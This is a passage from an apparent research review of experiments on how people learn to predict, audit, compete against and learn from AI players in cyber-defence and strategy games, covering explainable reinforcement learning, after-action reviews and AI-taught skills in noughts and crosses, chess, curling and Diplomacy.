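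A defender who watches at random in two-thirds of the rounds can expect to finish with 66.7 points whatever the attacker does. People gained about half of the points available above that level against the random attacker. They gained only a fifth against the adaptive attacker, even though it follows a simple rule and many more extra points were available.

Moisan and Gonzalez measured learning by whether people watched more often over time, and report that people learned only against the random attacker. This measure could easily have missed learning against the adaptive attacker, because people already watched in 67% of rounds on average, which is the ideal rate. Their timing differed from the ideal pattern, which is to switch between watching and not watching in two rounds out of three. People switched in only 36%.

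When the payoffs were fixed and known, people facing the adaptive attacker switched more (44%), and they switched more often as the game went on. They averaged 163 points. In another version, watching during a hack either earned or lost 10 points, with odds that people didn't know, and the average against the same attacker was 107. Uncertain payoffs made no reliable difference against the random attacker. It seems that people facing an adaptive opponent have to learn from small changes in its replies, which noisy results can hide. Defenders of a real network get much noisier results than people did in this game.

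### A program that predicts people

Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, reversed the roles, so that people attacked and a program defended by trying to predict what they would do. In each of 50 games, the person chose one of four attacks and the program chose one of four defences. The attacker's chance of winning ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the combination. Forty people faced each type of defender.

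The predicting program kept an estimate U of how much the person liked each attack and corrected it after every result:

ΔU = α × (R − U)

This is a simpler form of the Q-learning correction, where R is the result and α is again the learning rate. If α = 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a successful attack (R = 1) and falls to 0.4 after a failed one (R = 0). The program updated its estimates using each person's actual choices and results. Another version also adjusted α to fit each person.

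The simple program picked the best defence only about 7 percentage points more often than the 25% expected by chance, and the elaborate one only about 5 points more often. A defender with a fixed strategy did worse than chance, which means people had learned to get around it. Veksler and colleagues suspected that people facing a predictor had become harder to predict, so they ran another experiment in which they hid the elaborate program's ability at first. The program played a fixed strategy or a random mix for 30 games and used its predictions only in the last 20.

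Initially hiding the program's ability to predict choices made more people predictable. When the program used its predictions from the start, it could predict at least 40% of the last 20 choices for only 10 of 40 people. That number rose to 25 when people first played 30 games against the random mix, and to 32 when they first played 30 games against the fixed strategy.

Veksler and colleagues conclude that a defender should keep its predictive ability secret until a critical moment. But habit could also explain at least part of the result. After 30 games against a fixed defender, many people had probably settled on an attack that worked, and 20 games may not have been enough for them to give it up. Instance-based learning would also predict this. Veksler and colleagues also believe that some people learned to predict the predictor and do the opposite, because five of the 40 who faced it throughout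 matched its prediction in no more than 10% of their last 20 choices. This evidence is weak, because three or four people would be expected to score that low if all 40 had chosen at random.

An AI attacker could use the same method on a blue team. Aref and colleagues found that the defenders in their study were more likely to guard the same node again after a success than after a failure, a habit that a simple predictor can learn. A blue team facing such an attacker has to learn how the attacker behaves and avoid becoming predictable.

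### Learning attackers and switching sides

Gonzalez's research group at Carnegie Mellon University has since studied attackers that learn, but in simulations without human defenders. *A Cyber-War Between Bots* (Du, Prebot and colleagues, 2023) compared an attacker built on instance-based learning with an efficient, carefully optimised scripted one. The learning attacker could be harder to defend against. This fits Moisan and Gonzalez's results with people, but it doesn't show how well people would defend against such an attacker or whether practice would help.

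People might also learn without explanations by playing the attacker. Someone who attacks a network has to find its valuable machines and the routes to them, and may recognise the same plan later when defending. *Learning to Defend by Attacking (and Vice-Versa)* (Malloy and Gonzalez, 2023) tested this idea with a computer model that learns both roles and uses its experience in one to predict the beliefs, intentions and actions of an opponent in the other. The model defended better against a wide range of opponents than alternatives that aimed for optimal play without allowing for human biases.

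The results in *Learning to Defend by Attacking (and Vice-Versa)* also come from simulations, so the benefit for people is an untested prediction. An experiment could have one group attack for an hour and then defend for an hour, while another group defends for both hours. If the group that switched sides did better, explanations would need to be compared with this inexpensive alternative, which requires no access to the attacker's policy.

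### Why a description can go out of date

In Moisan and Gonzalez's game, an accurate description of the adaptive attacker can become harmful. Suppose a defender has watched in every other round for 20 rounds. This 50% share is below the two-thirds at which the attacker stops hacking, so the attacker has been hacking round after round. An observer tells the defender, correctly, "This attacker always hacks."

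The defender starts watching every round and earns 3 points each time. After ten rounds, the defender has watched in 20 of 30 rounds, or two-thirds, and the attacker stops hacking. Watching now loses 2 points per round. If the defender keeps trusting the description, the 30 points it earned are gone by round 45. The observer's advice was right at first but became wrong because the defender followed it.

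A better description would be "It hacks when you have watched less than two-thirds of the time." This stays true however the defender plays, because it describes how the attacker reacts. It also lets the defender work out the profitable pattern of watching twice and skipping once, which people rarely found in 100 rounds of practice. If the attacker is a neural network that keeps learning during an exercise, such a rule may be hard to find, and a highlight or reward breakdown made from an earlier version of the policy won't contain it.

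A correct description of the route taken by a fixed attacker, such as Beeline, stays correct however often the defender uses it. Expert Go players can likewise return to a weakness they have found in a program that doesn't change. But people also learn a short, fixed route by themselves within a few episodes, so an explanation is likely to spare them at most the heavy losses at the start. People learn less from practice against an adaptive attacker, so an explanation can add more, provided it describes how the attacker responds to the defender.

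## Experiments on predicting an AI player's moves and finding its faults

People who blocked early in the cyber games lost less. To block an attack before it succeeds, a defender has to know where it is coming, but the experimenters didn't ask people where they thought the attacker would go next. In a series of experiments that began in 2018, researchers at Oregon State University had people watch AI players in strategy games, predict their moves and look for faults in their reasoning.

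The participants never played against the AI. This made the measurements cleaner, because everyone could face the same decisions, but the experiments didn't test whether someone who predicts an AI better would also beat it. The programs were also small even for their time, so the results are better evidence of how people read explanations than of how well anyone can explain today's larger systems.

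### Fourteen predictions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, report an experiment with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The AI controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and had to attack one of the objects around it. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when friendly forts or cities were harmed. After destroying a target, the tank moved to a new map with its remaining health, and the game ended when the tank was destroyed. The AI therefore had to weigh earning points immediately against surviving to earn more later.

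For each of 14 decisions, people saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack and wrote down why. They saw the attack and the explanation for it afterward, so an explanation could help only with later decisions, usually on a different map. Depending on the session, people saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, everyone wrote a "rulebook" describing how the AI made its decisions.

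To make the reward bars, the designers split the points into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly forts, and trained the program to estimate each type c separately:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q_c(s, a) + α × (R_c(s, a) + γ × Q_c(s′, a′))

This is the Q-learning rule, except that a′ is the move the program makes next, which may be random during training, rather than the best move available. After training, the tank attacks whichever object has the highest total across the six types.

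The software makes a saliency map by changing one object at a time, as in the example of the deleted password. It may turn an enemy into a friend, shrink a large fort or change an object's health by 30%.

Suppose a damaged tank can attack a large fort or a small one. These numbers are invented, and the two types of reward left out are zero:

| Type of reward | Large fort | Small fort |
|---|---|---|
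| Damage to enemy forts | +70 | +40 |
| Destruction of enemy forts | +60 | +110 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −20 | −20 |
| Destruction of cities | −30 | −30 |
| Total | 80 | 100 |

The tank attacks the small fort. The bars show that the large fort offers more points for damage, but that the AI predicts it will destroy fewer forts if it starts there. They don't show the reason for that prediction. To make the saliency map, the software raises the tank's own health by 30%. The estimate for destroying forts rises from +60 to +120, so the tank lights up on the map. Changing a city's health moves the estimate by only 2, so the city stays dark.

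Someone who sees both displays can work out that the choice depends on the tank's health. But the map shows only the size of the change, so it doesn't show that better health would make the large fort a more attractive target. A viewer who guesses the direction wrong will predict the wrong attack when a healthy tank faces the same choice.

### Better rulebooks without better predictions

The researchers scored the rulebooks on four basic facts, each worth a quarter of the marks: the AI acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for subtler observations and deducted a little for mistakes.

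Anderson and colleagues found that people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote better rulebooks than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw bars, with or without maps, wrote reliably better rulebooks than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086). The two displays also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the AI was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps.

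The reward bars also revealed an error that was hard to see in the tank's play. The AI's estimates included heavy losses from hitting friendly forts, even for attacks on enemies. The AI had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and its estimates still reflected those attacks, although the trained tank never attacked a friend when it had another option. Only eight people described this error, and all of them had seen the bars.

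Neither display, alone or combined with the other, gave people a consistent advantage in predicting the next attack. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions, and the results varied greatly from one decision to the next:

- At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so explanations could add little.
- At three others, people with both displays were the least accurate group and people with neither were the most accurate. In one of these cases the tank attacked the weakest enemy. Someone without explanations predicted this for exactly that reason, while someone with both displays tried to combine several factors and chose the wrong target.
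- At two more, the tank attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Everyone who had seen only reward bars got one of these wrong.

Reward bars seemed to help people predict one odd habit of the AI. It ignored enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city, and most people expected it to defend the city. None of the six types of reward was for hitting a tank, so the bars contained a clue. Only 19 people predicted correctly at the decision where this habit was hardest to foresee, and 68% of them had seen bars. About half of all participants had seen bars, so a share at least this high would occur by chance about 8% of the time, which makes the benefit plausible but not established.

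The extra information also took effort to process. People with reward bars reported more mental demand than people who had only saliency maps (p = 0.007). Those with both displays had up to four times as many saliency maps to study as those with maps alone. They also felt more pressed for time than expected from the separate effects of the two displays.

A later experiment found a similar gap between describing an AI and predicting it. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024), 69 people watched two programs play a version of noughts and crosses on a nine-by-four board, where four in a row wins. Everyone saw charts of how one program scored each square. About half saw the original charts, and the others saw a redesigned version that added features such as exact percentages and a list of the program's five best moves.

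The redesign raised the average understanding score from 109 to 129, a gain that was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049). It did not improve predictions and appears to have made them worse. People with the redesigned charts were more likely to notice that the program did not consider its opponent's moves. This is important for understanding how the program plays, but it isn't enough to predict which of the remaining squares it will choose next.

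### Explaining a move by its consequences

Explanations improved predictions more clearly in an experiment reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019). The AI played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, put up buildings and train armies. To explain the AI's moves, the researchers' software represents the game as a network of causes. For instance, more barracks allow a player to train more soldiers, and more soldiers destroy more enemy units. The software learns from recorded play how strongly each quantity affects the next.

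When someone asks why the AI built a barracks, the software follows the network from that action towards the reward. The answer might be that the barracks will produce more soldiers, and the AI needs soldiers to destroy enemy units. A saliency map would show only that the number of barracks mattered.

About 120 online participants each saw a simplified causal explanation, a detailed one, a list of relevant quantities or no explanation, and then predicted a StarCraft II AI's next action by choosing from a list. Prediction scores differed between the four groups (p = 0.008), and people with the causal explanations did better than the comparison groups. Trust did not clearly improve, and Madumal and colleagues say their AI may not be a trustworthy player.

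Anderson and colleagues point out that these participants chose from a short list of actions, while their own could pick anything the tank could attack. This probably doesn't explain the different results, because the tank usually had only about four possible targets. A causal chain may carry over better to a new situation because it connects a move to a goal, which stays the same when the map changes. However, the software modeled causes and effects as linear relationships and tracked only nine quantities, and an attack on a large network may not fit such a simple model.

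*CausalXRL* (2026) asked experts to predict how an AI would respond to an opponent's action, which is closer to what a blue team needs to know about an adaptive attacker. The experts saw a position in a strategy game in which the enemy was starting to build heavy units. They had to choose the AI's plan for countering this from eight options, such as building a barracks and then ranged units, or gathering resources and building more workers.

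In *CausalXRL*, though, the experts with causal explanations could not go back to earlier positions, while those without explanations could. If the group with explanations predicted better, the explanations would be the reason, since that group could see less of the game. If it predicted no better, being unable to go back could have cancelled a real benefit from the explanations.

### After-Action Review for AI

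The Oregon State team suspected that the program in the tank game was part of the problem. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe how they switched to a program that plans ahead. It predicts the result of each possible move, the opponent's likely replies and what would follow. The explanation shows part of this tree of possibilities.

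They first compared this explanation tree with a version that left out the predicted future. The 11 people who saw the tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, and the 11 who saw the reduced version made 20. This suggests that people used the tree more, but comment counts don't measure accuracy.

The team also noticed that people were struggling to decide how to go about studying the AI. They borrowed a procedure from the US Army, which has used after-action reviews since the 1970s to discuss what happened in an exercise and why. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for one person judging one AI, with a facilitator to guide them:

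1. The facilitator explains the rules of the game and of the review.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. Before the AI moves, the reviewer writes down what should happen next.
4. After watching the move, the reviewer describes what actually happened.
5. The reviewer suggests why it happened, notes anything good, bad or interesting, and then reads the AI's explanation.
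6. The reviewer decides what the AI should have done differently and whether to let it make such decisions.
7. At the end, the reviewer sums up what went well, what went badly and what to change.

Reviewers repeat steps 3 to 6 throughout the game. Because they commit to a prediction before they see the AI's move, they find out when their idea of the AI is wrong. Someone who reads the explanation first can easily feel that the move was obvious.

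Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure on 65 experienced strategy-game players with no background in AI. A coin toss decided who would use it. Both groups watched the AI lose a StarCraft II match, which paused at two decisions, and predicted the AI's move before seeing it. Both then looked for problems in the same diagram of the AI's planning.

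The 33 people using the review also had to write down why the AI had acted as it did and what they would change. They had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another and answer questions about each problem they found. They could also label the problems. The other 32 could move around the diagram as they liked.

The diagrams contained ten known faults, five for each decision. The researchers had collected them from the AI's real errors and exaggerated those that were too small to notice. In one, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that made them, and it produced one per round. In another, the AI estimated its chance of winning at 99% after one move and 0.1% after a nearly identical one.

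| | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the known faults found) | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision (share of reports that were known faults) | 0.179 | 0.116 |

On average, people using the review found about 2.3 of the ten faults, while the others found 0.8. The difference in recall was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001), and the difference in precision was less certain (p = 0.046). Filing twice as many reports will find more faults by luck, but guessing more should not raise precision. The review therefore seems to have improved people's judgement as well as their persistence.

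We can't tell from this design which part of the review helped. The questions may have made people think harder, or the rule about finishing each row may have stopped them from skipping parts of the diagram. Both groups had the same explanation, so the experiment is evidence that the review helped but doesn't show whether the explanation itself did. Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and more than four in five of their reports didn't match a known fault. Some of the unmatched reports may have been fair criticism, because the researchers had told people that anything they considered a problem counted as one.

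A blue team could do the review in the break after a round, when nobody has to defend a network. The review is also easy to try, since it consists mainly of questions and a rule about when to read the explanation.

### Pictures of what the AI needed to see

Two other experiments asked people to diagnose a single hidden flaw in an AI, much as auditors of language models do. In both, the explanation was a picture of a situation in which the AI would have acted differently.

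*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) used Space Invaders, an arcade game in which a ship shoots at rows of descending aliens. The researchers trained one AI normally and another with its own ship hidden from it. Both earned similar scores, and people could not reliably tell from watching which one had the flaw.

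To make the explanation, a neural network redrew an image from the game, changing it as little as possible to make the AI choose a given alternative action. The viewer saw both images and a third that highlighted the differences. The new image might show the ship in another place for the normal AI, but never for the flawed one, because the ship's position could not affect the flawed AI's choice.

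Thirty people watched a video of each AI, tried to identify the flawed one and guessed what it couldn't see. They then studied 20 explanations and answered again. Another 30 did the same with a simpler type of explanation, which showed the most similar image in which the AI had acted differently, taken from 25 million recorded frames.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn images: identified the flawed AI | 57% | 90% |
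| Redrawn images: also named the exact flaw | 0% | 60% |
| Recorded images: identified the flawed AI | 63% | 47% |
| Recorded images: also named the exact flaw | 0% | 17% |

Someone guessing at random would identify the flawed AI and name its flaw 12.5% of the time, so the 17% is close to chance, while the 60% is far above it. The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, but the recorded images didn't help people find the flawed AI, even though they were genuine. They often differed from the original image in many ways, and people couldn't tell which difference mattered. The redrawn images looked slightly artificial but differed from the original in fewer ways.

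Some of the improvement may have come from a chart people saw before answering the second time, which showed their own judgements about what each AI paid attention to. Several said it had influenced them. But the people with recorded images saw the same kind of chart, so it can't explain the large gap between the two groups.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. The robot had learned its task in a fixed layout, and the researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone watched a video and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing what the robot would have needed to see to take the right action.

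Singh and colleagues trained a "reverse world model" to make these pictures. An ordinary world model predicts the result of an action, while the reverse version takes the desired result and the action that should have produced it, and predicts the situation before the action.

People with the pictures identified the cause of the failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. The pictures helped in all four test scenarios. Accuracy was 86% with pictures and 33% without when the researchers had moved an essential object, and 27% with pictures and 3% without when they had removed an object the robot didn't need. People with the pictures also reported less mental workload and took about as long as people without them.

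The task suited the explanation unusually well. Singh and colleagues had deliberately made the robot brittle by training it on only one layout, so a picture of what it needed would probably look much like the original room. Finding the cause was then mostly a matter of comparing that picture with the real room. But an attacker trained on many networks has no single expected layout to compare with the real one.

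### Telling similar opponents apart

When developers retrain a red-team program, a blue team may need to know whether the new version plays differently. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, tested how well people can judge such differences. They took a program that plays four in a row on the nine-by-four board and made five worse versions by adding random noise to one layer of its neural network. They asked ten people to rank all six from best to worst.

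Ranking the programs avoids a weakness of prediction tests. As the number of possible moves grows, people rarely predict the exact move, and a guess right next to the correct square scores no better than a wild guess. A ranking can earn partial credit, and the researchers could check it against a tournament in which each pair of programs played 1,000 games.

Each person had two hours to watch games of their choice, with charts showing how a program scored every square. Seven people ranked the best program correctly and seven the worst, but only three correctly ranked the third-best and three the fourth-best. When these two met in the tournament, the third-best won 526 games and the fourth-best won 474. Someone who only watched them play each other would need to see about 2,900 games for an 80% chance of detecting such a small advantage.

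The choice of opponent greatly affects how different two programs look. Against the fifth-best program, the third-best won 91% of its games and the fourth-best won 59%. A gap that large would usually show up after about 25 games with each. Two versions of a cyber attacker might likewise look identical on one network and very different on another. A blue team comparing them should therefore vary the network before studying the explanations in more detail.

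Dodge and colleagues found that people who watched many games briefly ranked the programs better than people who studied a few closely. The four who watched the most games placed an average of 4.25 programs correctly, compared with 2 for the five who studied fewer games at length. Both people with perfect rankings were among those four. One of them saw the best program lose to the worst but wasn't misled, having also seen the best program win four other games between the two.

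When asked what had helped them in the explanations, the people who watched many games often answered "nothing" or didn't answer. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and nobody ranked the programs without seeing explanations. But the results are at least a reason to consider that reading explanations leaves less time for watching the opponent.

### Would better predictions win the game?

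The Minecraft experiments by Paleja and colleagues give a direct reason to doubt that predicting an AI's moves helps people beat it. The decision tree helped people predict what their robot would do next, but it did not help them build faster. That robot was a teammate, so the result may not apply to an opponent. However, several features of the experiments with AI players also suggest that better prediction may not help people win.

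Prediction scores count every move equally, but the outcome of a contest may depend on only a few. Suppose an attacker makes 14 moves, of which ten are routine and four lead to valuable servers. One defender predicts only the ten routine moves. Another predicts six routine moves and all four dangerous ones. Both are right 10 times out of 14, but only the second can protect the servers. In the tank game, nearly everyone predicted correctly when the map contained a single enemy, but those predictions would have helped an opponent little.

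The defender also has to find a countermove and make it in time. People in the tank game had up to eight minutes for most decisions, while people with forecasts in the attack game typically spent about 6.5 seconds on a round.

Finding a fault doesn't guarantee an advantage either. The Space Invaders AI that couldn't see its own ship scored almost as well as the normal one, so an opponent may gain little from exploiting that fault. Similarly, a planning program may predict something impossible in the next round and still choose a good move.

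People can sometimes beat an AI without predicting its exact moves. A player who knows that the four-in-a-row program doesn't consider its opponent's moves can start building a line and expect that the program won't deliberately block it. The player then only needs to know whether the program happens to take a square in that line. The redesigned charts in the study by Hamid and colleagues helped people notice this weakness but apparently made their predictions worse. If the participants had then played the program, the group with the lower prediction scores might well have won more games.

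## Experiments on playing better after being taught by an AI

The people who predicted the tank's attacks didn't have to play the game. Other researchers have used an AI's explanations to teach people a game, then scored how well they played without the explanations.

Several of these experiments follow a standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988, which has three levels (Ai, Langer and colleagues, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, 2025). A weak learning system only improves its own performance. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong one also makes people measurably better at the task than studying examples alone would. An explanation that people like and understand but that doesn't improve their scores therefore doesn't meet the ultra-strong criterion.

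*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* turns the standard into a number:

explanatory effect = accuracy after explanation − accuracy after unaided study

One group studies examples with explanations, and the other studies the same examples without them. Both groups then answer new questions without help. If people get 70% right after explanations and 60% right after studying alone, the effect is +10 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanations did harm. Because both groups practise, the effect measures only what the explanations add to practice.

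### Noughts and crosses in disguise

The researchers began with noughts and crosses. Their program learned rules for winning, which they translated into short texts and pictures of the board. Undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in separate trials, and the explanations had no consistent effect on any group. The adults already knew the game and had little left to learn. The researchers think the pupils had too much information to take in.

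They therefore disguised the game. In the Island Game, nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The islands correspond to the rows of the original grid, and the resources to its columns and diagonals, so the best moves are the same, but the game is hard to recognise.

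Participants first chose a move in 15 positions. A good player could win five of them in one move, five in two and five in three. In training, participants chose between two moves in each of nine positions and were then told which was right. One group was also shown why the right move worked and the wrong one failed. Everyone then chose moves in rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15 positions, with no explanations shown.

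Ninety people on Mechanical Turk took part. The main analysis covers 58 whose first scores were close to average, 29 in each group. The researchers also tested students at the University of Bamberg, but only two of the nine students analyzed had studied alone, too few for a useful comparison.

### The "two pairs" rule

The rule for winning in two moves is easiest to follow on the ordinary grid. It is X's turn:

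| 1: X | 2: O | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5: X | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9: O |

A pair is two of a player's marks on a line whose third square is empty. A player can win in two moves by making a move that creates exactly two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. X can do this by taking square 4, which makes one pair with square 5, threatening a win at square 6, and another with square 1, threatening a win at square 7. O can block only one. Taking square 6 would make only one pair, which O would block by taking square 4.

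X also has to check O's pairs. If O held squares 3 and 9 instead of 2 and 9, taking square 4 would still give X two pairs, but O would win immediately by taking square 6.

Without the rule, X has to look ahead through five possible moves and four replies to each, checking 20 positions for a winning move. The rule lets X count pairs instead.

The rule for winning in three moves adds a step at the start. Suppose X is on square 1, O is on square 2, and the other squares are empty. X takes square 5 to make one pair, and O has to block it at square 9. X then has no pairs left, and the board matches the position shown above, so X can use the two-pairs rule. To apply the full rule, the player has to remember how many pairs to make at each step and what position the opponent's forced reply must leave.

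| Win available in | Result for people who saw explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | No better than people who studied alone |
| Two moves | More accurate than people who studied alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Less accurate than before they saw the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The two groups had started at the same level on both two-move and three-move positions, so the same lesson helped people with one kind of position and apparently harmed them with the other. The experiment had only five questions of each kind, so it measured each person's skill only roughly.

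### Why an explanation can make people worse

The researchers explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem without it.

The researchers estimate mental work by counting the symbols a person has to process. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square, and every further position the person considers adds more. The rule for winning in one move is to complete a line, which people would look for anyway, so it doesn't reduce the work. The two-pairs rule does reduce it, because people no longer have to look ahead.

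To measure length, the researchers count how many different sets of rules a learner would have to search through to find the right one:

number of possible rule sets = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of statements in the rule, m is the number of templates for a statement, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a statement. The program had four templates, two concepts (moving and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per statement. Each extra statement therefore multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32.

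The researchers estimated from people's written accounts of their moves that the online participants could manage about two statements and the students about four. There are 1,024 possible rule sets with two statements and about a million with four. The three-move rule has seven statements, which gives about 34 billion possibilities.

These limits are less certain than they look from the arithmetic. The researchers derived them from the same experiment they used to support the theory, so the theory still needs a test on new people and new rules. A long rule also doesn't have to do harm, since people could ignore it and play as before. The researchers suspect that people learned and applied only part of the rule. A defender could make the same mistake by remembering "guard the server the attacker has a password for" and forgetting the exception that follows.

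Even the helpful rule was hard to put into words. Thirty of the online participants described some of their moves in writing. People with explanations wrote 37 accounts of two-move wins, only 2 of them high-quality, compared with 1 of 33 for people without explanations. Nobody wrote a high-quality account of a three-move win.

### Later lessons in sorting and finding faults

The group next taught 124 people to sort fruit by weight using a balance (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*). Participants learned to merge two rows that were already in order and to sort a jumbled row. Some learned merging first and others sorting first, and half of each group saw explanations of merging.

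Among the 79 people in the analysis, those who had learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations made no significant difference to either skill. Ai and colleagues had predicted that explanations would not improve merging, because applying the machine's rule took as much work as solving the problem directly. The result fits that prediction but is weak support for it, because with groups of about 20, the experiment could well have missed a moderate benefit. The order of the lessons had a clearer effect, and any trainer can change it without access to an AI's policy.

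The 2025 experiment used language models to write the explanations. The task was to find one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test splits the possible faults into two equal groups, so that either result rules out half of them. The score depends on how much information a test provides:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of possible faults in the smaller group. With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, the maximum, while one that separates a single gate from the other seven scores about 0.54.

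A program learned the strategy as logical rules. Language models then turned the rules into explanations, other models rated the explanations, and the researchers checked the best-rated ones for errors and chose from those. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 studied alone, 62 read the models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by human experts. To test transfer, everyone also looked for a blockage in a system of water pipes and for a number in an ordered list, two problems with the same underlying solution.

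The three groups did not differ reliably on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). However, models used as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made kind from the research group's earlier experiments, including the Island Game. A high rating from another model was therefore poor evidence that people would learn. The machine-written explanations came from models including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, and newer models may write better lessons.

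Ai and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. In this group, the experts' short explanations improved performance on circuits compared with studying alone (p = 0.046) and with the models' longer texts (p = 0.038). The results for the other two tasks are a reason for caution. The benefit appeared among people who had read slowly on the list task, but among people who had read quickly on the pipe task, where it was limited to the hard problems. Brevity does not obviously explain why the benefit appeared in opposite groups of readers.

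*Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) describes a tutoring program that had modest success outside games, teaching people an AI-discovered strategy for choosing projects. On test trials, the people it taught outscored those without a tutor by 0.35 standard deviations and those with a dummy tutor by 0.31. Their clicks also came closer to the near-optimal strategy, by 0.58 and 0.56 standard deviations respectively, so people can apparently copy much of a strategy without gaining as much in score.

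### Showing the move or giving the reason

*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) separated the effect of showing people good chess moves from that of explaining them. Sixty people who knew the rules but were not experts played endgames on three consecutive days against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. They started every game from a position they could win in fewer than five moves.

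The experimenters randomly assigned people to four conditions:

- no help
- a highlight on the best move
- the highlight and a reason from Stockfish's own scoring, such as danger to the king or a pawn that can advance safely
- the highlight and reasons that could also mention a capture, a check or a coming checkmate, which the researchers had added

Each day, people played three test games without help, three games with the assigned help and then three more test games without it. Das and Chernova scored the test games by the share that people won, with half credit for a draw or for reaching the ten-move limit. They also ranked each move against all the legal alternatives.

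The groups performed similarly on the first day, and the differences grew after that. People given the fullest reasons won more than people given no help or only highlights. Their moves also ranked higher than those of people given no help, but not reliably higher than those of the highlights group. Neither highlights alone nor reasons from Stockfish's scoring alone brought a reliable benefit.

People seem to have learned little from seeing about 18 good moves a day. It is less clear that the reasons alone produced the improvement. The successful version also contained extra information about captures and checkmates, and its advantage over the version without this information was not statistically significant. People may have learned partly just to look for checkmate, which is good advice but explains little about how Stockfish chooses its moves. The experiment also had no placebo explanations,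 unlike a later chess experiment, so the text may have helped partly by making people pay attention.

People given the fullest explanations believed from the first day that they had improved more than people given highlights or no help, but the groups' results didn't differ until later.

A curling experiment gives clearer evidence that giving reasons helps people learn. In *Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions*, Silva, Bowling and Lelis (2021) taught 122 people using a single shot chosen by a program that finds strategies by playing both sides of a simulated match. One group saw only the shot, and another also saw explanations from a simpler baseline system. The third group saw "what if" cases, which showed slightly different shots and how much each would reduce the chance of winning.

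In one such case, the program's intended shot gives a 63% chance of winning. That chance falls by 5 percentage points if the stone crosses the centre line and by 12 if it doesn't reach the line. A learner can see from this that the stone's position relative to the line matters, and in which direction.

When tested on new positions without help from the program, people who had seen the "what if" cases scored much higher than the other two groups. In their written answers, most of them used ideas that most of the others had missed or failed to apply. But Silva and colleagues had picked the shot because it involved several important ideas, so a typical move from a learned policy might teach people less.

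### Advice to weaker Diplomacy players

Advice without reasons can still help players while they can see it. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. The advice came from Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy at a very high level and can negotiate in ordinary language. Forty-one people played in 12 games against each other and AI players.

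Each turn, the software randomly gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. It did not explain the suggestions. Gu and colleagues estimated how each kind of advice affected the number of supply centres (the game's points) that a player gained or lost in a turn.

Players gained most with advice on both moves and messages, and a little with advice on moves alone. Advice on messages alone had a negative effect. The estimate for turns without any advice was small, at about −0.05 centres per turn, or one centre over 20 turns. Newcomers accepted 33% of the suggested moves and experienced players 6%. Newcomers' planned moves matched the program's suggestions less at the end of a turn than at the start, so they weren't following it blindly.

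Gu and colleagues conclude that advice can bring newcomers up to the level of experienced players. But their statistical model has separate terms for advice and experience, so it can't show whether newcomers benefited more than others. In five games where newcomers received both kinds of advice, only one newcomer was eliminated. This is encouraging, but the countries they played or the opponents they faced could also explain it.

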